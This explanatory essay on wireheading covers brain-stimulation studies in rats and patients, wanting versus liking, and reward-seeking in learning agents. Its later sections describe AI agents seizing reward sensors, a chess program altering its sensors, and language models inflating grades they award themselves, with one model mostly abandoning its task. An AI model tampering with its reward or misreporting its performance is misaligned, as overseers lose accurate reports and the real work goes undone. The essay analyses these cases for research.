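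In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2015 study of rats, the experimenters kept the current on for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose. This doesn't refute the old belief about starvation, though the researchers say it does so "unambiguously", because their rats did not have to choose between pressing a lever and eating. But a wirehead whose current is always on would not have to choose either, and in that respect these rats are a better model of one than Olds's were. The comparison is weaker because nobody knows whether the rats enjoyed the stimulation.

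Some rats with electrodes in particular brain areas will neglect food to the point of danger if they have less than an hour a day for both eating and stimulation. This preference is remarkable, but it falls far short of showing that any animal with an electrode in its brain wants only stimulation.

### One reward or several

Retellings of Olds's work usually leave out his finding that rats pressed more at some sites when they were hungry, while at others the rate depended on sex hormones. One castrated male stopped pressing even for the strongest current tested as its hormone levels fell, but after a testosterone injection it would press for the weakest. Across 16 rats, the sites where hunger raised the rate tended to be those where testosterone lowered it, and vice versa. Olds concluded that the brain has separate reward systems for food, sex and so on.

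This fits the hypothesis that natural selection produced many separate drives, which is one reason to expect people to have many values. But separate systems might still feed into one total. By 1970 Olds thought the brain might add up rewards and punishments in a single area, so that an animal is always in one state "somewhere between very good and very bad". He considered this theory possible but not established. The lever experiments can't show whether there are several values or one value with several sources.

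### Patients with a switch

Human patients, unlike rats, can describe what the stimulation feels like. In the 1950s Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients with epilepsy, schizophrenia, depression and other severe conditions. The neuroscientists Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge describe the results in *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* (Scientific American, 2012). By Heath's account, patients who had been almost catatonic with despair smiled, talked and giggled, but their symptoms came back when the current stopped. Heath gave a few of them buttons so they could stimulate themselves.

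Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old gay man he called B-19. Heath was trying to change the man's sexual orientation and treat his depression. In one three-hour session, B-19 pressed the button about 1,500 times, or once every seven seconds, a little slower than Olds and Milner's first rat. Heath reported that B-19 felt "pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)". When the staff took the unit away, B-19 protested and pleaded for a few more presses.

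B-19 clearly asked for more stimulation. His feelings are less certain, because he described them to Heath, who was trying to change him, and Heath is the source for what he said. Kringelbach and Berridge suspect that the stimulation made him want more of it without giving him much pleasure.

In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with chronic pain who had an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensation. She could adjust the current herself at home, and it gave her erotic feelings as well as relief. She came to spend whole days stimulating herself. She ignored her family and her hygiene, and she developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device away from her, but each time she soon demanded it back.

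Doctors now treat several disorders with deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted device delivers a steady current. The treatment occasionally makes patients euphoric. Matthis Synofzik and colleagues (2012) described a man who received it for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. As his neurologist raised the voltage, he became extremely happy, but at the highest setting the feeling was too much for him and his anxiety returned. He and the neurologist agreed on a moderate setting. The next day he asked for slightly more, to be a little happier over the following weeks, and the neurologist refused.

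Kringelbach and Berridge mention one of their own patients, an amputee with pain in his missing limb. Stimulating part of his brain stem relieved the pain and also gave him deep feelings of pleasure. They don't describe any compulsion to repeat the stimulation.

We can't estimate from these cases how many people would become compulsive, since doctors write up patients like the woman with the sore finger because they are unusual. In a 1970 review of the early human work, Olds called the reports "often confused" but repeatedly positive, and wrote that patients who stimulated themselves were happier and deteriorated less than patients on drugs. He gave no figures and was not a neutral judge of his own discovery, but he would have had trouble writing this if most patients had behaved like B-19.

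### Preferences before and after

John Stuart Mill thought we should compare two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. By that test, the patient B-19 is a better judge of brain stimulation, since he had felt it, than anyone who refused an imaginary machine in a questionnaire.

One reply is that someone can press a button without thinking they should. The woman who begged her family to hide the device was driven to use it by the current but didn't want to be. Something similar seems to happen in rats. Warren Roberts found brain sites where a rat would press a lever very rapidly if it had to stay in the box but would quickly escape if it found a way out, so the pressing alone would have wrongly suggested that the rat liked being there.

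This reply weakens the inference that people value what they are compelled to do, but it doesn't support the claim that they value things besides pleasure. A hedonist can say that the woman's day-long sessions deprived her of more pleasure than they gave her, and that this is why she begged for help. Her case is evidence that a person can be driven to do something she doesn't endorse, but we can't infer from it what she valued instead.

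The man who asked for a higher setting is harder to dismiss. He was calm, he had tried several levels, and he made his request a day later. If many patients made requests like his, we could reasonably think that people who have never felt the current underrate it. But he asked only to be a little happier, and he had found the strongest current unpleasant. He seems to have wanted a better mood in an otherwise ordinary life, which is much less than wireheading and which many people who refuse wireheading would accept.

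Mill's test also has a problem, because the stimulation may change the preferences of the person judging. Suppose a pill made people so fond of railway timetables that they gave up their jobs and friends to read them. Everyone who took it would know both lives and would choose the timetables, but we would not conclude that they had really wanted timetables all along.

In Olds's laboratory, Carol Kornblith briefly stimulated rats' brains while they were in the part of a large enclosure that they liked least. That part often became the one they liked most, though nothing about it had improved. Two seconds of current could alter a rat's behaviour for as long as seven days. A reward signal strengthens whatever came before it, so the resulting preference is poor evidence that the thing preferred was worth having.

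A hedonist can fairly object that the current differs from the corner, which was only a place where something good had happened. The current may itself be the good thing, and people who have felt it may know something that the rest of us don't. But the current also changes their desires, so a person who has just had it can't easily tell whether they want more because of what they learned or because of that change.

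A person's preference before the operation can also be mistaken. A man who dreads water may refuse to learn to swim, then be glad a month later that his sister made him learn. Few people would say that his earlier refusal, made in ignorance, showed what was good for him. Status quo bias could likewise make someone's refusal of a wire a poor guide to what is good for them. It would be arbitrary to trust the earlier preference just because it came before the operation.

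Someone who had lived with the stimulation, gone without it long enough to lose the urge, and still remembered clearly how it felt would be a better witness than either. The charge of ignorance would be serious if most people in that position asked for the stimulation back, knowing what they would give up for it, and weak if most declined. Neither B-19 nor the woman with the thalamic electrode was in that position when they asked for more. Even then, the answer might depend on how well anyone can remember an intense pleasure, and there is no obvious way to settle disagreements about that.

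Where the two preferences conflict, there may be no fact about which is the person's real one. Like status quo bias, this possibility does more to defend prudential hedonism than psychological hedonism, which is a claim about people as they are before any brain stimulation. A psychological hedonist can still attribute a refusal to ignorance when the person doubts that stimulation would feel so good. But ignorance doesn't explain the refusal of a mother who accepts that it would feel better than anything she has known, and who refuses because her children would grow up without her.

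## Experiments that separate wanting from liking

Kringelbach and Berridge suspect that B-19 wanted the current more than he enjoyed it. They base this on more than thirty years of experiments in which liking a reward (the pleasure of receiving it) changed separately from wanting it (the motivation to get it). In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Muehlhauser cites similar experiments as confirmation that people desire more than pleasure. The experiments are good evidence for the suspicion about B-19 but much weaker evidence for Muehlhauser's conclusion.

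### Measuring a rat's pleasure

A rat can't say whether it enjoys sugar, so researchers put a little solution into its mouth and watch how it reacts. A sweet solution makes the rat stick out its tongue rhythmically and lick its paws, while a bitter one makes it gape and shake its head. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, point out that human babies make similar faces on their first day of life, and so do apes and monkeys. These reactions aren't fixed reflexes, since a hungry rat licks more in response to sugar than a full one does, and a rat that has learned to associate a sweet taste with illness gapes at it.

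Researchers measure wanting by how fast an animal runs for a reward, how hard it works, how much it eats, or whether it approaches an object that signals the reward. With people, they can use ratings. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) describes a questionnaire in which drug users report how pleasant it would be to take the drug and, separately, how much they want to take it.

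An animal's facial reaction is only indirect evidence of what it feels, however. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that science cannot determine whether animals feel anything when they react. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, replies that we can't be certain about other people's feelings either, so demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard. That is fair, but Berridge also thinks that people can have liking reactions without being conscious of any pleasure. Hedonism is about felt pleasure, so the animal results are most relevant to it where human reports agree with them.

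### Taking dopamine away and adding more

Until the late 1980s, Berridge and most other researchers in the field believed that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced pleasure. The main evidence was that animals given dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stopped working for food. But they might have stopped because they no longer enjoyed the food or because they no longer wanted it, and only a separate measure of liking can distinguish the two.

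Berridge's group used a toxin to destroy the dopamine supply in rats' brains. Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, report that rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant areas never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. When the experimenters put sugar solution into the rats' mouths, their faces showed as much liking as ever. The rats could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that acted on a different chemical increased their liking, so their facial reactions were not just a fixed reflex.

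People with Parkinson's disease also lose much of their dopamine. They rate sugar, chocolate milkshakes and vanilla milkshakes as pleasant as other people do, even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. In other studies, drugs or diets that reduced dopamine signalling made people want cocaine or food less, but people rated what they got just as pleasant as before.

Extra dopamine increases wanting. Mice with a mutation that raises their dopamine levels run faster for a sweet reward, but don't seem to like it any more than other mice do. Rats given amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, work harder for sugar when they encounter a signal for it. Their behavior looks more like repeated temptation than constant pleasure. According to Berridge, each surge of effort fades within a minute or so of the signal ending, even though dopamine stays high throughout.

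Human studies also separate wanting from liking. L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine, does not make ordinary people rate their pleasure higher. When people take amphetamine, the size of the dopamine surge predicts how much they want more of the drug much better than it predicts how much they like it. At least 15 per cent of Parkinson's patients on certain newer drugs, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly, develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping. They typically don't report intense pleasure, and the compulsions usually decline when doctors reduce the dose.

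In an experiment by Fischman and Foltin, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either and said that both were placebos and that they chose each equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine, can increase liking itself, but only at a few tiny sites that Berridge and Kringelbach call "hedonic hotspots". Their effect on liking depends on where in the nucleus accumbens the researchers inject them:

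| What the researchers did | Effect on wanting | Effect on liking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destroyed nearly all dopamine in rats | Abolished it | None |
| Reduced dopamine signalling in people | Lowered it | None |
| Raised dopamine in rats and mice | Raised it | None |
| Injected an opioid into a rat's hotspot | Raised it | At least doubled it |
| Injected the opioid further back | Raised it | Halved it |

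If dopamine doesn't produce pleasure, it is still unclear why cocaine and amphetamine feel so good. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that these drugs also release the brain's own opioids, and that people may partly mistake intense wanting for pleasure. The opioid explanation can be tested, but the second explanation lets researchers discount any report of pleasure that doesn't fit the theory.

### A salt signal that rats had never liked

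Muehlhauser also cites a 2009 experiment by Amy Tindell, Berridge and colleagues to show that animals can want something they have never enjoyed. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes the experiment. Rats learned that one tone came before a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea, which they found disgusting. A second tone came before sugar, and a third was followed by nothing. The researchers recorded cells in the ventral pallidum, an area that passes on signals from the reward system. Only the sugar tone made these cells fire strongly.

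The researchers then gave the rats drugs that drained sodium from their bodies overnight and created an appetite for salt. The rats had never felt this appetite before, because laboratory food contains plenty of salt. When the researchers played the tones again without any solution, the cells fired at least as strongly for the salt tone as for the sugar tone. Their response to the other two tones did not increase.

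The rats tasted no salt until the test with the tones was over, although Muehlhauser writes that the researchers were feeding it to them during the recordings. The actual order makes the result more impressive, because the rats had no chance to discover that salt now tasted good. But the firing of these cells is only an indirect measure of wanting, and cells in the same area also respond to pleasure.

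Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, gave rats at least 50 squirts of salt, each after a metal lever slid out of the wall. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The first time they saw the lever after losing sodium, they went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They also pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pressing had never earned them anything. Once their sodium levels had recovered, they partly returned to avoiding it.

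Over 80 per cent of the rats also made liking faces at the lever, with no salt in their mouths. They had never liked salt, but they seem to have taken some pleasure in the signal for it, so a hedonist can say that they were pursuing a pleasure they anticipated. However, the rats began approaching the lever within seconds, while the liking faces came near the end of its appearance, so the pleasure may have resulted from the wanting rather than caused it.

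Even if pleasure came first, it may not have been what the rats wanted. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post quotes a summary of the early twentieth-century philosopher G. E. Moore, who thought that desiring something can involve pleasure even when the desire is for the thing itself. For example, a man who wants his daughter to visit may smile at the thought, but he doesn't necessarily want her to come so that he can smile.

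Zhang and colleagues propose a formula for the sudden change in the rats. *V* is the value an animal has learned to attach to a signal, and κ is a positive number that represents its bodily state and equals 1 if that state hasn't changed since learning. The strength of wanting is either *V* × κ or *V* + log κ. Multiplication suits ordinary hunger, which makes a good thing more attractive, but multiplying by κ can't turn a negative value positive. If *V* for the salt signal is −1.3 and κ is 5, multiplying gives −6.5, and the rats should avoid the signal even more. Adding the natural logarithm of 5, which is about 1.6, gives about 0.3, so they should approach it.

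On a simple learning account, the rats have only the stored value *V* and would have to taste salt in their new state before they could revise it. The formula captures how their response can change without that taste. But it only describes the reversal and doesn't predict it, because the researchers choose between multiplying and adding according to whether the signal changed from bad to good.

Generalising from salt is also risky. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a 2019 study of rats, salt is the only food known to switch between punishing and rewarding an animal as its bodily needs change.

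### How far researchers disagree

In *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, Muehlhauser says he has found no major expert who disputes that pleasure, motivation and learning are distinct parts of the reward system. Robinson and Berridge complain that some prominent addiction researchers still write as if less dopamine meant less pleasure, but they think most of the field no longer does. Experts disagree more about what dopamine does and how often wanting and liking separate in ordinary life.

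*Putting desire on a budget*, a 2012 review, describes experiments by John Salamone in which changing an animal's dopamine did not change which food it preferred when both were free. When the animal had to work for the better food, more dopamine made it work harder. Dopamine might make animals more willing to work for what they already prefer, without making anything more attractive. That would explain many of the results on effort, but it is harder to apply to the salt lever, which the rats started to nibble even though it brought them nothing.

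A more recent paper, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), accepts that dopamine can change wanting without changing liking, but argues that wanting normally works by influencing how rewarding things are. It says the exceptions often come from artificial interference with dopamine or from disorders such as addiction. Muehlhauser needs evidence about what healthy people want in everyday life, and if this is right, the experiments provide little. They would still apply to wireheading, because an electrode is artificial interference.

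### What the electrodes probably did

In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein studied rats with rewarding electrodes in the hypothalamus. The current made the rats eat at least four times as much as normal, but their facial reactions to sugar showed no extra liking and, if anything, more disgust. This counts against a popular explanation that the current made food taste better.

Berridge and Kringelbach acknowledge that this doesn't settle whether the current itself felt good. A rat could feel intense pleasure from it without finding sugar any sweeter. They therefore also rely on reports about patients, whose electrodes often set off urges to drink or have sex. Berridge describes a woman who, when doctors stimulated her brain, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. A German man realised during his first stimulation that he had never visited Cologne Cathedral, and he went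 there the day after his operation. If current can suddenly make someone want to visit a cathedral, it can presumably also make someone want to press a button. Each press would then create an urge to press again, even if none felt especially good.

This explanation fits some patients better than others. B-19, the amputee and the woman with the thalamic electrode all reported pleasant feelings, not only an urge. Kringelbach and Berridge could say that some of these people mistook wanting for pleasure, but nobody has an independent way to check. It is more reasonable to conclude that some electrodes produced real pleasure, and that the number of button presses is a poor measure of how much.

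The first step of the wirehead argument is that wireheading would give a person the most pleasure or reward. If "reward" means a signal that strengthens behaviour, Olds's electrodes came close to maximising it. There is no good evidence that anyone has maximised pleasure. An electrode designed to do that would probably have to reach the hotspots, each about a cubic millimetre in a rat and perhaps a cubic centimetre in a person. It might have to activate several at once, because suppressing one hotspot in a rat stops stimulation of another from increasing the rat's liking.

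Such a device still seems possible. Opioids in the hotspot make sugar more pleasant to rats, and rats also come to prefer the place where they were injected. Philosophers can therefore still stipulate a wire that gives the greatest possible pleasure, as long as they don't cite B-19 as someone who had one.

Berridge's account also weakens the objection that people refuse wireheading because they don't know what they would be missing. If B-19 mostly felt an urge, his pleading is little evidence of what a pleasure machine would offer them. But people who refuse can't cite anyone's experience of such a machine either.

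### From wanting to many values

Muehlhauser argues that since dopamine can make us want something more without making us like it more, pleasure cannot be the only thing we want. A psychological hedonist can reply that people pursue the pleasure they expect, so a gambler might keep playing a slot machine because he hopes for a thrill, even if he is disappointed each time.

That reply doesn't cover every case. Zhang and colleagues describe "irrational" wanting, in which an addict has a powerful urge to take a drug despite recognising that it won't be very pleasant and wishing to abstain. Some addicts may be trying to escape withdrawal, which hedonism can explain, but others relapse without any distress, long after withdrawal has ended. The cocaine users in Fischman and Foltin's experiment neither felt nor expected any pleasure from the button they favoured. A hedonist could say that they didn't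 know they were favouring it, so this was not an action in the relevant sense. But psychological hedonism would then explain only what people do for reasons they are aware of.

The experiments are therefore some evidence against the strongest form of psychological hedonism, but they don't show that people have many terminal values. An animal that cared about nothing except sugar could still want it, like it and learn where to find it through separate processes, so the separation isn't evidence of how many different rewards there are.

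The commenter on Muehlhauser's post who proposed a wire that drives liking, wanting and perhaps learning similarly complained that values such as travel, companionship and status did not follow from the neuroscience. Another commenter feared that people who had given up on maximising pleasure would just start maximising the brain activity that goes with wanting.

The improved wire is a good objection to Muehlhauser's inference, but it doesn't explain why people refuse it. Suppose a man wants his sister to recover from an illness. If a surgeon stimulated the part of his brain that produces wanting, he would want something very much, but his sister would still be ill. He might also stop caring about her and want only the current. He can foresee this, which gives him a reason to refuse.

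An even more serious problem is that wanting in the laboratory sense is not the same as valuing. Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish an urge, which reward cues can trigger, from an ordinary desire based on what a person remembers and expects. The two usually occur together, but an addict can have an overwhelming urge to take a drug and a sincere desire to quit. If every urge revealed a terminal value, the Parkinson's patients would have started to value gambling for its own sake because of their medication and stopped when the doctor reduced the dose.

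The addict's desire to quit is a better guide to what they value, but it doesn't show that they value anything besides pleasure. Addiction makes many people miserable, so a hedonist would want to quit too.

Liking may also separate from valuing. Rømer Thomsen and colleagues suggest that some people with depression may still react to pleasant things in the moment but no longer value them as they did. If so, even a perfect pleasure machine might give someone pleasure that they didn't care about.

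The salt experiments give slightly better support for the idea of many drives. Losing sodium made the salt tone attractive without affecting the sugar tone, so Zhang and colleagues allow κ to differ between appetites. Like Olds's discovery that hunger and sex hormones affected different electrode sites, this suggests that the brain has several partly separate appetites. It does not come close to showing that love, knowledge and justice are separate terminal values.

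### Whether pleasure is one feeling

Berridge and Kringelbach think introspection may mislead philosophers who doubt that very different pleasures share a single feeling. In brain scans, food, sex, drugs, music, art and the company of loved ones all activate a largely overlapping network. Activity in one part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, tracks pleasantness especially closely. Its response to a food declines as people eat their fill and enjoy it less, although the taste hasn't changed.

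Even if two pleasures activate overlapping areas in a brain scan, that doesn't prove they feel the same. Scans may be too coarse to separate neighbouring groups of cells that respond to different pleasures, and they don't show which areas produce the pleasure. Patients who lost most of their prefrontal cortex to surgery, including the area above the eyes, seemed to keep most of their capacity for pleasure. Experiments that increase liking provide better evidence about causes, but most of them test rats with sugar.

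Buscicchi uses neuroscience to defend the view that pleasure is a single kind of feeling that can be part of otherwise very different experiences. He rejects Heathwood's theory that pleasures are experiences people want for their own sake. Rats without dopamine seem to be a problem for that theory, since they like sugar but make no effort to get it. Heathwood could reply that effort is a sign of wanting only in the laboratory sense, and that an animal might want a taste to continue without being able to act on that desire.

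The wirehead argument doesn't depend much on whether pleasure is one feeling or several. If it is several, a hedonist has Bramble's reason to turn down a wire that produces only one of them, and has several terminal values, all of them pleasures. If it is one, hedonism is a simpler theory, but we still need to explain why someone would refuse every pleasure the wire could offer.

### A common scale of value

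In 2012 the neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued from brain-imaging studies that an area low in the front of the brain represents the value of very different rewards on a common scale, which lets people compare them. Berridge and Kringelbach also write of a "common currency", but they mean that different pleasures share a brain network. Levy and Glimcher's scale is a different idea, because an option's value on it could reflect anything the person cares about, not only pleasure.

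People whose choices fit this scale may still want many different things, rather than only a high score on it. A house surveyor can combine damp, noise and the size of the garden into a single price, though they remain different features of the house. A utility function similarly gives each outcome one number, and the formula behind the number can have one term or hundreds, so a common scale doesn't show how many goods there are. It is good evidence that people can trade different goods against each other, and it counts against the idea that some goods are impossible to compare.

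Berridge and Kringelbach describe an analysis of many brain-scanning studies in which money and other abstract rewards activated parts of the orbitofrontal cortex further forward than those activated by tastes. The brain could still represent these rewards separately and then compare them on a common scale.

To support the claim that all values reduce to one, researchers would have to show that people care about the brain signal itself, however it is produced. Someone who did would happily let a surgeon raise it with an electrode. When a mother refuses the electrode for her children's sake, the signal in her brain is presumably higher for refusing than for accepting. That difference reflects her preference for staying with them and gives no reason to think she wants the signal itself.

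## Reward signals in learning agents

Artificial agents are easier to study than people because programmers can write an aim into them directly, or train them and then test what they pursue. When a mother refuses a wireheading electrode, nobody can inspect her brain to see what she was aiming at.

Reinforcement learning makes a program more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. Textbooks often describe this as learning to maximise reward. That could mean that training produces behaviour that happens to earn high reward, or that it produces an agent that seeks reward.

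### Two agents and one sensor

Suppose a robot looks after a greenhouse. A sensor in the soil sends it a reading of 10 if the soil is moist at the end of the day and 0 if it is dry. The robot can water the plants, which leaves the soil moist 80 per cent of the time. It can do nothing, in which case there is a 10 per cent chance that a neighbour waters them. Or it can fix the sensor's reading at 10, which leaves the plants dependent on the neighbour.

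A reward agent picks the action with the highest expected reading, which is the sum of all possible readings, each multiplied by its probability given that action. A utility agent scores states of the world with its utility function and picks the action with the highest expected score. Here the function gives 10 to moist soil and 0 to dry soil.

| Option | Chance of moist soil | Expected reading | Expected utility |
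| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water the plants | 80% | 8 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Seize the sensor | 10% | 10 | 1 |

The reward agent seizes the sensor while the utility agent waters the plants, even though both have the same beliefs about what each action would do. They would make the same choice if the sensor were out of reach.

They would also behave alike if the robot were clumsy. If an attempt to seize the sensor succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attempt has the same result as doing nothing, the expected reading is 10*p* + (1 − *p*), which exceeds 8 only when *p* is above about 78 per cent. A reward agent that is bad at tampering therefore waters the plants. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) makes the same point with a chess program that gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing. The program will try to win if it is moderately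 intelligent, but will alter its sensors if it is intelligent enough.

The utility agent might still cheat by rewriting its utility function so that every state scores 10. Whether it does depends on which function it uses to judge the change. The rewrite is worth 10 by the new function but only 1 by the current one, because the plants would probably go dry. Tomasik (2014) suggests that this choice of function is roughly what separates agents that wirehead from agents that do not, though he calls his argument speculative.

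He explains people's refusals in the same way. Suppose a woman's utility function adds her own happiness to half the happiness of each of her two children. A machine would make her 10 units happier, but each child would lose 12 units without her. Her utility would fall by 2, so she refuses, even though she would be content once inside. If the machine would make her 15 units happier, she would accept.

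Everitt and Hutter remark that a reward agent would enter Nozick's experience machine and a utility agent would not. This is true only if the utility function scores something outside the agent, and they acknowledge in an appendix that some utility functions favour self-delusion. A person who valued only their own pleasure could judge every option by their current values, with no confusion about what is real, and still choose to wirehead. So when someone refuses on reflection, their refusal depends on what they value, not just on the fact that they judge by their current values.

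The greenhouse robot also refuses to wirehead, although it has only one simple terminal value, moist soil. An agent's refusal to wirehead is therefore not evidence that it values many things.

### Reward as evidence

Somebody has to write a utility agent's utility function, which is easy for a goal like keeping soil moist but very hard for one like making people happy. Everitt and Hutter therefore propose an agent that starts out uncertain about the right utility function and learns about it from rewards. The agent treats a high reward as evidence that the current state is good. Tampering with the reward signal, like taking the battery out of a smoke alarm, changes the reading without changing the state itself.

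Uncertainty about which function correctly scores outcomes does not by itself stop the agent from tampering. In one example, a chess agent gives a probability of two-thirds to a function that scores a loss as −1 and one-third to a function that scores a loss as +1. Both score a neutral position as 0. The agent can lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. Because only the second function scores a loss as 1, this reading would make the agent certain that the second function was correct. It would then value the loss more than the neutral position, having arranged the evidence to support the goal that is easier to satisfy.

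Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting what the agent may do. For each state an action might lead to, the agent predicts the reward reading twice, once from what it knows about its sensors and once from its current beliefs about which states are good. It may take the action only if the two predictions agree. If an action would leave the sensor stuck at 1, the agent is certain from its knowledge of the sensor that the reading will be 1, but its beliefs about value give that reading a probability of one-third, so the rule forbids the action.

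Under this rule, they prove, the value of an action *a* reduces to

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) × *C*(*u*) × *u*(*s*),

where the sum runs over all states *s* and all candidate utility functions *u*. *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to *s*, and *C*(*u*) is the agent's present confidence in *u*. The reward reading has dropped out. Losing the chess game is now worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1), or −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from rewards, since the rule only stops it from choosing in advance what it will learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not, and neither should holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

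They also ran a small simulation with five situations and four sensor conditions: honest, reversed, stuck at the lowest reading and stuck at the highest. The reward agent always chose the sensor stuck at the highest reading. Under most settings, the rule allowed the other agent to choose only the honest sensor.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the designer can supply a suitable set of candidate functions and make the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is honest, which Everitt and Hutter leave partly open. The rule removes the agent's incentive to tamper, but the agent might still tamper by accident, or somebody else might tamper with the agent.

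Pleasure may work partly like this for people. A woman who enjoys talking to a new colleague might take that as a sign they could become friends, and she would not want a pill that produced the same feeling during conversations with someone she disliked. A hedonist can reply that enjoyment is also good in itself, whatever it is a sign of. The model shows how an agent could rely on reward in everything it learns without seeking reward, but it does not refute the hedonist's claim.

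### Turner's argument that reward is not the aim

Everitt and Hutter assume that an ordinary reinforcement learner is a reward agent. Alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training will not usually produce one. The essay covers methods that directly strengthen or weaken an agent's tendency to act in certain ways, including the widely used algorithms PPO and REINFORCE.

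Turner describes someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Those thoughts may have been about seeing friends or about the shop being close by. If the person was not thinking about reward, the reward does not strengthen any thought about reward.

Suppose a trainer presses a button that strengthens a robot's recent behaviour whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot gets better at recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. Later it learns what the button does. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, since training has never strengthened any plan to do so. The robot could also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into an agent that cares about the button and leaves rubbish on the floor. Because it currently aims to put rubbish in the bin, it would have a reason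 not to press the button.

One objection is that training selects for agents that earn high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only in a room with blue walls, selecting for reward also selects for reaching blue walls, yet few people would predict that the robot will become obsessed with them. Similarly, evolution selected for people who passed on their genes, but most people do not treat that as their main aim in life.

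Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world to take cocaine. But they require the learner to explore far more than any real person or robot does.

Turner thinks this is why people usually do not wirehead. Reward trains them to care about things such as dogs, and they can see that wireheading would end that caring. This agrees with the earlier reply to Silverstein, that a love of truth might come from pleasure without now aiming at pleasure. Turner adds an account of how this could happen, so a hedonist can't infer from the brain's use of reward in learning that people ultimately want reward or pleasure. But his account is a hypothesis about the brain, and he offers no experiment on people to support it.

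Turner makes some concessions to the hedonist. He thinks that many people value reward weakly and some value it strongly. In a footnote he imagines a choice between pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure without the pizza, and guesses that most people would take the pleasure if they weren't very hungry. He also accepts that an agent can become a reward-seeker if it is already thinking about reward when reward arrives. For example, someone who sits down to eat thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" strengthens that thought.

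The LessWrong post *Two notions of a goal* points out that people keep learning while they act, unlike many artificial agents, which stop learning when their training ends. Someone who refused to wirehead for the sake of their dogs could therefore lose that motive if another person switched the current on. Turner's account predicts this. It explains why people avoid the first dose but gives no reason to expect them to stop after it.

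### Why capable learners might seek reward anyway

Those who expect capable learners to seek reward have a good answer to the comparison with blue walls. Walls are blue in one room, but a modern language model trains on thousands of different tasks that have almost nothing in common except that something grades the answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that working out what the grader will score highly is a reliable strategy under almost any reward. The more tasks a model trains on, the greater the advantage of that strategy over learning a separate aim for each.

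Further training may not remove a model's tendency to aim for the grader's approval, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns as much as one that pursues its developers' goals. Training can distinguish the two only where the grader and the developers disagree, and in those cases the model that follows the grader earns more reward.

Turner anticipated part of this, writing that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, although it would strengthen doing the tasks just as much. He also said he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Such a model has read about rewards and graders before this training, so it can produce thoughts about them from the start. The rubbish robot, by contrast, learned what its button did only after it had acquired other aims.

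The disagreement is therefore mostly about what an agent thinks about during training. Turner's argument is strongest when the agent doesn't think about reward, and the opposing argument is strongest when predicting reward is useful in every task.

### Agents that grade themselves

Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment, whose summarisation results appear in the first section, also tested single-digit arithmetic and judging whether film reviews were positive. When the model's own grade was its reward, the grades exceeded its true accuracy by about 0.20 on reviews, far less than on summaries. When an outside score set the reward, the models did not overrate themselves on arithmetic or reviews, where the right answer is clear.

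Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks when it controlled its own reward. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do the task.

Africa and Ting prove that an agent in this position does best by awarding itself full marks. If honest work earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than the maximum of 1, then tampering earns at least 1 − *r* more. But this does not show that the models in their experiment were seeking high grades. Africa and Ting trained them with REINFORCE, which strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward, in this case giving a high grade. Turner would predict the same behaviour from models with no interest in reward. The experiment also used only two small models, and tampering only required writing a number.

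### Needs that an agent can reset

Tomasik suggests that simple reinforcement learners will tend to wirehead unless they get bored or gain less from each additional reward. Hunger works roughly like this, because food is less attractive on a full stomach. An agent should have little reason to tamper with a reward that can yield only a limited amount.

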